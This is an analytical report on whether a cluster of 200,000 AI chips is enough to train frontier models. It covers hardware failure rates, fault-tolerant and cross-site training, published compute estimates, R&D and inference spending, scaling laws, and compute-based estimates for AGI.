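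If the failure rate per chip stayed the same, 200,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every 15 minutes. Later figures from Meta vary widely around this estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that would mean one every 25 minutes at 200,000 chips. But it also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, which would mean one every nine minutes at 200,000.

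Failure rates depend on more than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs that averaged 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama 3 run had 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often.

The causes of interruptions have also shifted. Faulty GPUs were the most common cause during the Llama 3 run, at 30% of unexpected interruptions. On the later 32,000-chip job, after Meta had worked on the problem, faulty computation in the GPU caused 7%, and the chips' memory had become the most common cause at 23%.

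The worst faults produce wrong numbers without stopping anything. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with two trillion weights had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

Meta's test at 100,000 chips and its Llama 3 run both used H100s. The newer Blackwell systems had problems at first. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, the predecessor of the GB300 rack. The copper wiring that connects the chips in a rack was still unreliable after extensive testing, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. Patel and Nishball expected the industry to solve these problems quickly. Reflection's Beam run has since shown that training on about 6,000 GB300s is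 possible, although its low overall utilisation suggests that interruptions can still waste a lot of computing time.

### Recovering without stopping every chip

Engineers traditionally deal with failures by regularly saving the state of the training, called a checkpoint, and restarting every chip from the latest checkpoint when something fails. This works well at moderate scale. Meta's 32,000-chip job spent 95 to 97% of its time training, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps spare machines ready and quickly removes suspect ones without first looking for the exact fault.

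At 100,000 chips the method breaks down because restarts take longer and failures become more frequent. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. A restart took up to ten minutes in total, so a failure every 18 minutes could leave only eight minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. A 200,000-chip run would fail every nine minutes and hardly progress.

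One way to handle a fault is to restart only the copy of the model that contains it. This was tested on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 copies of the model running on 8,192 chips each. When one copy was shut down, the other 11 paused and then continued without it. To rejoin, the repaired copy loads the current weights from a healthy one while the others continue training, and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. After the copies exchange gradients, all 12 have the same weights again.

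The pause lasted about three minutes. If a full repair takes ten, each 18-minute period has three minutes paused, seven with 11 of the 12 copies running and eight with all 12, or 80% effective training time. This seems to leave out another stall of about 100 seconds when the copy rejoined, which would lower the figure to about 72%. But the engineers traced half of the three-minute pause to a bug and to a system that smooths changes in power consumption, and said they had since found solutions for both.

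With a failure every nine minutes, a three-minute pause after each one would leave 200,000 chips idle a third of the time, so the method would need these improvements. Its effect on the finished model is also uncertain at this scale, because Meta could run only one short test on the full cluster. In longer experiments on 256 GPUs, removing and restoring copies made no visible difference to the final quality.

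While the 98,000 chips were running, each did about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. This makes utilisation of around 40% more plausible for very large clusters, but only while they are training.

### Training across buildings and campuses

Meta's test covered several buildings, but they were close together and shared one network. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several locations if they cannot get enough electricity at one.

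Training one model across two campuses requires a link that can carry trillions of bits per second. Suppose the model has three trillion weights and each training step takes 20 seconds. If each campus first adds up the gradients from its own copies of the model, it needs to receive only one number per weight from the other. At 16 bits each, that is 48 trillion bits per step, or roughly 2.4 trillion bits per second on average, the capacity of six 400-gigabit links. The real requirement is several times higher, because most of the gradient isn't ready until late in the step. Delay matters less, because a signal takes only about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre.

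A developer with its own fibre could therefore, in principle, synchronise training across distant campuses. *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a system tested on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres, says that training across sites usually relies on shared lines with limited capacity, where slow transfers delay the rest of the run. It calls dedicated high-capacity networks impractical, but a company that spends over $15 billion on a cluster may find a dedicated network worth the cost.

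The alternative is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, the two campuses in the example would need an average of only 2.4 billion bits per second. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested training across three supercomputers with different hardware. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, communication added only 6% to the running time. But after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Its loss was about 6% higher, a much larger penalty than the 1 to 1.5% from training in 4 bits. Sites dropped out four times, but the system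 lost no training data and used none twice. The test used a single small model, so the penalty could be quite different for a large one, but the result gives no reason to think that distant sites can replace a single cluster without making the model worse.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most chips generate attempts and only a minority update the weights. The attempts are independent, so the chips that generate them don't need to exchange gradients. They periodically receive new weights and send back text, which is tiny by comparison. The main drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

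*TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the two kinds of work in separate data centres. When every generating chip fetched the new weights over the slow connection between the sites, each waited 7.8 seconds. TensorHub sends the weights across once and then distributes them inside the second data centre. The first two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the others less than half a second.

Failures are also less disruptive. The system in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) checks whether a broken machine was generating attempts or updating weights, restarts only what it has to, and keeps the attempts already under way.

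If a developer split 200,000 chips between the two kinds of work in the same proportion as Reflection did for Beam, only 31,000 to 41,000 would have to work in lockstep. Meta has run jobs near the lower end of that range with few losses. The other chips could be almost anywhere with a decent connection.

### The largest documented runs

Published evidence becomes thinner as the runs become larger.

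| Job | Chips | What the developer has published | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | results from a three-month job | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | a detailed account of the full run | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | failure statistics | 95 to 97% |
| Meta, four buildings | about 98,000 | a short test | 80%, calculated |
| xAI, Colossus | more than 150,000 | a company statement | no figure |

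Salpekar and colleagues write that developers of later models have used 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, but they are describing the general scale of training, not a specific run. Meta's short test is the largest job in the table with published measurements. A single run on 200,000 chips looks feasible, since Meta has shown about half that number working together and xAI claims three quarters of it, but no developer in the table has documented one.

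Pretraining is considerably easier at a single site, mainly because each copy of a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Each of Meta's copies took 8,192 chips, so a cluster of 200,000 could hold about 24 copies. Different copies can run in different buildings, and perhaps in different cities with enough fibre, though published tests across distant sites have so far been far smaller.

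## What the most capable models have needed

Training the largest model with a published compute estimate would have taken about ten weeks on 200,000 H100s. Most of the leading models of 2023 to 2025 with such estimates would have taken less than ten days. There is much less evidence about the leading models of 2026, but it suggests that 200,000 GB300s are enough for the final training run. A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users.

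### Published estimates

The leading American developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from chip numbers, costs or test results. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is about a third as fast, so at 30% utilisation this comes to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the usual estimate for GPT-4.

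Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4.5 (2025) from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. Satellite images and a third-party estimate of a Microsoft site at Goodyear, Arizona, suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably lasted 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. The middle estimate used here is their geometric mean, about 2.6 × 10^26.

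xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. The usual figure is 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, is slightly higher at 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, which allows a rough check. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, so each hour would have cost $1.42. Renting an H100 typically cost about $2 an hour, but xAI owned its chips, so the two estimates are compatible.

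The evidence for Anthropic's models is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on company comments suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It inferred a figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the older Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores. That method assumes that more compute makes better models, so the result can't be used as evidence of that. Epoch AI labels both estimates low-precision.

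The table shows how long each run would take on 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 200,000 H100s | Time on 200,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 days | 1 day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 5 days | 2 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 2.6 × 10^26 (1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26) | 38 days (18 to 82) | 15 days (7 to 33) |
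| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 67 days | 27 days |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 73 days | 29 days |

200,000 GB300s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days, even if each chip did no more useful work than Reflection's did when it trained Beam.

The best models weren't always the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of 200,000 H100s would have needed about nine days to train a model with three times GPT-4's compute.

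### The leading models of 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Neither company has published how much compute it used to train these models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The claim that 200,000 chips are enough to train the current leaders is therefore an inference.

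*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB300, and that 400,000 more were coming. The report doesn't give the length of the run. If 100,000 of these chips match the GB300's speed and run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.8 × 10^27 in seven months. The total would be higher if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers or many more than 100,000 chips.

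The comparison with the draft export rule holds however long the run took. If the run used 100,000 GB300s, the draft's figure of 200,000 chips would finish the same job in about half the time if they were GB300s, and would take about a quarter longer if they were H100s. Even if "more than 100,000" meant 200,000, the draft's figure would match it.

Less is known about the other models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*, but may have used only part of the site. Anthropic divides its work among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, and doesn't publish the proportions. Nvidia says frontier training in general takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs. That range is too wide to show how many chips these models needed, and Nvidia has an interest in large numbers because it sells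 GPUs.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record for training compute had kept rising at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2026 and would reach 5 × 10^27 around the end of the year. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 200,000 GB300s about nine and a half months in 16 bits, slightly longer than Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing. It would take about six months if 8-bit training gave the same speedup as measured on H100s. So 200,000 GB300s are probably enough for the models of 2026, but the margin may already be small for the largest runs.

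### Where the GPT-5 figure comes from

*OpenAI's compute power grows 15x for GPT-5*, an issue of an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI added more than 60 clusters and more than 200,000 GPUs to launch GPT-5. This suggests the GPUs were for inference, although a common claim is that OpenAI trained the model on 200,000 GPUs. If the new clusters held the 200,000 chips, they had about 3,300 each on average. Chips spread across clusters this way suit user requests, which are independent of one another, much better than a single pretraining run.

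The size of the model's training run also makes the claim doubtful. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Even at the high end of the compute estimate for GPT-4.5, 200,000 H100s would have finished that run in 82 days, and they would probably have finished GPT-5's sooner. The newsletter's figure isn't evidence that OpenAI used 200,000 chips, though it could have done so for a short run.

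OpenAI could improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute because it had found a better way to use compute. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. The estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

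Applying the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more post-training data. Each experiment would also have cost more, because the larger model takes longer to generate its attempts. Meanwhile, competitors were releasing new models, and Anthropic's had been consistently better at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

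Developers can't save compute this way for long. By one estimate, they can increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and tripling post-training from then on would greatly increase the total. Reflection has already passed that point with Beam, which used more than twice as many chip-days for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The reported number of chips for Astra is consistent with that forecast.

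### Training runs, experiments and users

A developer with 200,000 chips rarely wants to use all of them for one model. When the H100 was the mainstream chip and OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. Using around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed them for experiments and inference.

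OpenAI's spending shows how large those other needs are. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion, or 26% of all computing costs, on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending, or 7% of all computing costs, went to the final training runs of released models, the largest of which was GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion, or 66%, went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

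These shares are approximate. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Part of the R&D figure also depends on how many years OpenAI spreads its research costs over. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two Chinese companies have since published their R&D computing costs because they were selling shares to the public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those costs with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

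| Company | R&D computing costs | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They converted FLOP into dollars by assuming a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining, lower values for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without that family of models the share would be about 12%, which is a lower bound because the calculation still includes the R&D spending on them. Experiments usually leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than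 of the spending.

Inference has since become more important at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company divided its computing capacity roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. At Anthropic, inference's share has fallen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't publish a precise split. It also says that it has had less computing power than its customers wanted, so inference might have taken a larger share with more chips.

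### What 200,000 chips are enough for

At the end of 2025, each of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks used more than the equivalent of 200,000 GB300s (about 505,000 H100-equivalents). The last column compares that amount with each developer's total.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | 200,000 GB300s as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 29% |
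| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 32% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 42% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 51% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 82% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers and other products. OpenAI's figure is better supported because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which roughly tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts.

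A cluster of 200,000 GB300s is probably enough for a final training run. It would not have covered either OpenAI's R&D or its inference for around a billion users at the end of 2025. Each used half of the company's capacity, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and 200,000 GB300s amount to 58% of that, or roughly 500,000. The cluster might have been enough to serve Anthropic's customers, which would have taken 320,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents if it used between 27% and 44% of the company's capacity at the time. These inference comparisons are rough, because peak speed is a poor guide to how many requests a chip can handle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index from November 2026 that also takes memory and communication between chips into account.

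A company that had to do everything on 200,000 GB300s would be in a weaker position. If it divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, final training runs would get 7% of the year's computing, equivalent to the whole cluster for about 26 days. At 40% utilisation in 16 bits, that is 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4. The company could still train a larger model by postponing experiments, limiting its service to users or learning from other companies' experiments.

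### Companies with many chips and with few

xAI is the best example of a company that rose quickly by buying chips. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and less than two years later it had Colossus and the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. But the advantage in training compute didn't give it a similar lead in capability. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than models trained with less compute. In September 2026, none of the three highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's ranking came from SpaceXAI, even though the company owned the world's largest AI data centre.

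SpaceXAI now rents much of its hardware to Anthropic, a competitor. The contract is worth up to $120.5 billion and will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. The deal shows that a developer can have a leading model while renting its chips from a company without one. It doesn't prove that SpaceXAI lacked good uses for the chips, since renting them out may be more profitable than training with them.

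Meta had plenty of chips when it developed Llama 4 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the 98,000 H100s in Meta's later network test could have done in 18 days at 40% utilisation. Unless Behemoth's run was several times larger than that, Meta used only a modest part of the compute available to it. Ample hardware therefore doesn't guarantee a leading model, though it's unclear from this case whether a much larger run would have helped, or whether the weakness lay in the data, design or organisation.

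DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used much less computing to train R1 (2025), which came close to OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. R1 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about an eightieth of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and about 1,100 H100s could do it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage because it leaves out reinforcement learning and the experiments before the final run. If final runs accounted for 12 to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D computing, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole effort would have taken four to eight times as much computing, which is still less than 10,000 H100s could do in three months.

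DeepSeek also benefited from following others. A company behind the frontier can read publications, study how existing models behave, or know that a result is possible before spending money on it. It can also train on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. If followers save on experiments, they should use a larger share of their R&D computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

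Some states have access to large numbers of chips but no leading AI developer. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train its Metabrain model, about half the compute used for GPT-4 and three times that used for pretraining DeepSeek's R1. Aramco is not among the leading AI developers by any common measure. Malaysia has even more hardware on its territory. At the capacity expected for October 2026, the site in Johor Bahru could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, yet none of the developers that Epoch AI tracks is Malaysian.

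The same is true of most of the world's AI chips. The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of everything manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI likewise concluded that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The owners of the other chips mostly aren't trying to build frontier models. Because there are so many of these chips, one can infer little about a company's or a country's models from its chips alone.

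### Data, staff and algorithms

Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a company needs. If reasoning techniques allow the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, a company that knows them can do with 20,000 chips what would take another company 200,000. The advantage is temporary, because competitors learn the techniques and can then apply them on larger clusters.

Data is harder to replace. For reinforcement learning, a developer needs tasks that are difficult, varied and possible to grade automatically, and people have to design them. Epoch AI cites a shortage of such data as one reason OpenAI didn't scale GPT-5's post-training further. Chips can help somewhat, because a large model can generate training data for a smaller one. This makes training compute harder to define, because the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the larger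 one.

The effect of staff is the hardest to measure. Researchers choose the experiments and interpret the results, and much of what a company learns from R&D spending stays with the people who did the work. That may be why xAI could catch up so quickly after hiring experienced researchers, but the available figures don't show how much was due to them and how much to Colossus. Computing does cost more than staff. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

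A company seems to need a large stock of chips to stay at the frontier, although DeepSeek got close with far fewer. The top three models in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which used the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, by the central estimates. Google DeepMind used the second-largest number of H100 equivalents but had no model in the top three. Success probably also leads to more chips, since a company with a successful model can raise the money to rent them.

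## What could make computing power relevant to AGI

No law or agreed standard sets an amount of computing at which artificial general intelligence (AGI) begins. The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Laws use compute thresholds for other purposes, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. A January 2025 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the export of unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed no model had yet reached that level. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 GB300s would perform that many operations in six days.

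People who call a cluster relevant to AGI may mean that it has enough computing power to do one of these things:

- train an AGI
- run many copies of one
- automate much of the research that leads to one

Each of these needs a different amount of computing.

### Scaling laws

The main reason to think that more compute could produce an AGI is scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used in training and the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%, provided the developer also chose a suitable model size. Some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

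Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many weights and took about as much compute to train.

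Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in one of the paper's formulas and refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before. The constant, 1.817, is the error that no model can remove, because text itself is unpredictable. The other two terms are the avoidable error from having too few weights and too little data. The table combines the formula with the 6 × N × D rule and 20 tokens per weight. Its rows cover a run the size of GPT-4's, one the size of Grok 4's, 90 days on 200,000 GB300s, and a possible record run at the end of 2026.

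| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Avoidable error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.4 trillion | 8 trillion | 0.084 | 1.90 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.047 | 1.86 |
| 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.7 trillion | 73 trillion | 0.038 | 1.86 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 0.031 | 1.85 |

These figures don't describe real models, and the formula behind them comes from experiments with far smaller ones, but they do show the general pattern. Increasing compute 25-fold, from GPT-4's level to Grok 4's, cuts the avoidable error by 44% but the total loss by only 2%.

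### From prediction to general ability

A lower loss is useful because good prediction often requires understanding. To predict the last line of a proof, for example, a model has to follow the argument. Models with a lower loss generally do better on tests, but individual skills improve much less regularly than the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded.

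Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A gradual improvement in accuracy per token then produces a jump in the score. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time gives a correct answer in 11% of cases, while one that reaches 95% per token does so in 60%.

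Both papers point to the same difficulty for forecasters. A scaling law can predict a larger model's loss fairly well, but predicting whether the model could do a scientist's job also requires knowing how loss translates into that ability. Nobody has measured this for general intelligence. Reinforcement learning makes the prediction harder still, because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

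### Estimates based on the brain

Some forecasters have therefore used the human brain as a reference point. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated the compute needed for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, based on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. A person of 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does roughly 10^24 FLOP while growing up and learning a profession. Cotra also estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans did a total of 10^41 FLOP. Her several estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain fell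 between these two figures, and differed mainly in how long the network would have to work on a task before getting feedback on whether it had succeeded.

She gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% and the evolution estimate 10%. After adding assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms, she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she revised that date to about 2040.

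At 40% utilisation, 200,000 GB300s do 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. GPT-4's training took 20 times as much, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough for AGI with the algorithms of 2023. The same cluster would need about 16 trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP. This range is too wide to show whether 200,000 chips are enough for AGI.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) used a central estimate of 10^36 FLOP for training an AGI with 2022 algorithms. That is about 600 million times what 200,000 GB300s do in 90 days. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, they would close the gap in about 18 years without additional hardware.

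Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that engineers will build AGI differently from how evolution built brains, so the amount of computation in brains is weak evidence of how much a machine will need. Cotra's defenders can reply that a poor reference point is better than none, but the objection is strong.

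People in 2026 disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Revell reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared that it did. If he is right, 200,000 GB300s are probably enough to train an AGI, since they are probably enough to train the leading models of 2026. But Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang may have been using a modest definition of AGI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the latest models are still nowhere near superintelligence, which is a much higher standard than AGI.

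### Why more compute may not be enough

More computing power may keep making models more useful even as the improvements in prediction shrink. In the table above, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 1%, but small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes the task 13% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 37% of the time.

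Text could also run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 17 times what 200,000 GB300s do in 90 days. A cluster of this size would therefore probably not exhaust the supply, although the best text would run out sooner.

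A more basic objection is that today's methods may lack an essential idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at particular tasks is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. If current models are bad at this and scale doesn't help, no number of chips will turn them into an AGI. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this objection. Sutton wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight into a particular problem.

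The history of reasoning models partly supports both men. These models depended on a new training technique that greatly reduced the pretraining they needed, but the technique takes a lot of compute.

The computing power needed for AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "competent" AGI, which does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, from "expert" AGI, which reaches the 90th percentile. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model could meet the "competent" standard years before it could work autonomously, and the compute needed for each might differ by orders of magnitude.

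### How many copies 200,000 chips could run

The number of copies of a model that a cluster can run at once is easier to estimate:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A "copy" here is one task or conversation in progress. Copies share the chips and the stored weights, so a chip can process hundreds of them at once.

Nvidia published a suitable measurement in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets New Inference Records in MLPerf Debut* (2025). In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, GB300s running DeepSeek's R1 produced 2,907 tokens per second per chip while answering a stream of user requests. The benchmark's rules allow at most 80 milliseconds per token, so each user gets at least 12.5 tokens a second, several times faster than a person speaks. For 200,000 chips:

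200,000 × 2,907 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 46.5 million copies

This is close to a best case, because R1 has only 37 billion active weights and the benchmark's texts are only a few thousand tokens long. An AI that works on a problem for hours has to keep much more text in memory. R1 stores about 70 kilobytes for each token, so a copy with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 7 gigabytes. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold only about 41 such copies, even if it stored nothing else.

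Larger models reduce the number further. A model that used all 3.7 trillion weights in the third row of the scaling table would need about 100 times as much arithmetic per token as R1. The last row below assumes it would have about one-hundredth of R1's throughput.

| Model and use | Copies per chip | Copies on 200,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| R1, short texts | 233 | 46.5 million |
| R1, 100,000 tokens per copy | about 41 | about 8 million |
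| 3.7 trillion active weights, short texts | about 2.4 | about 470,000 |

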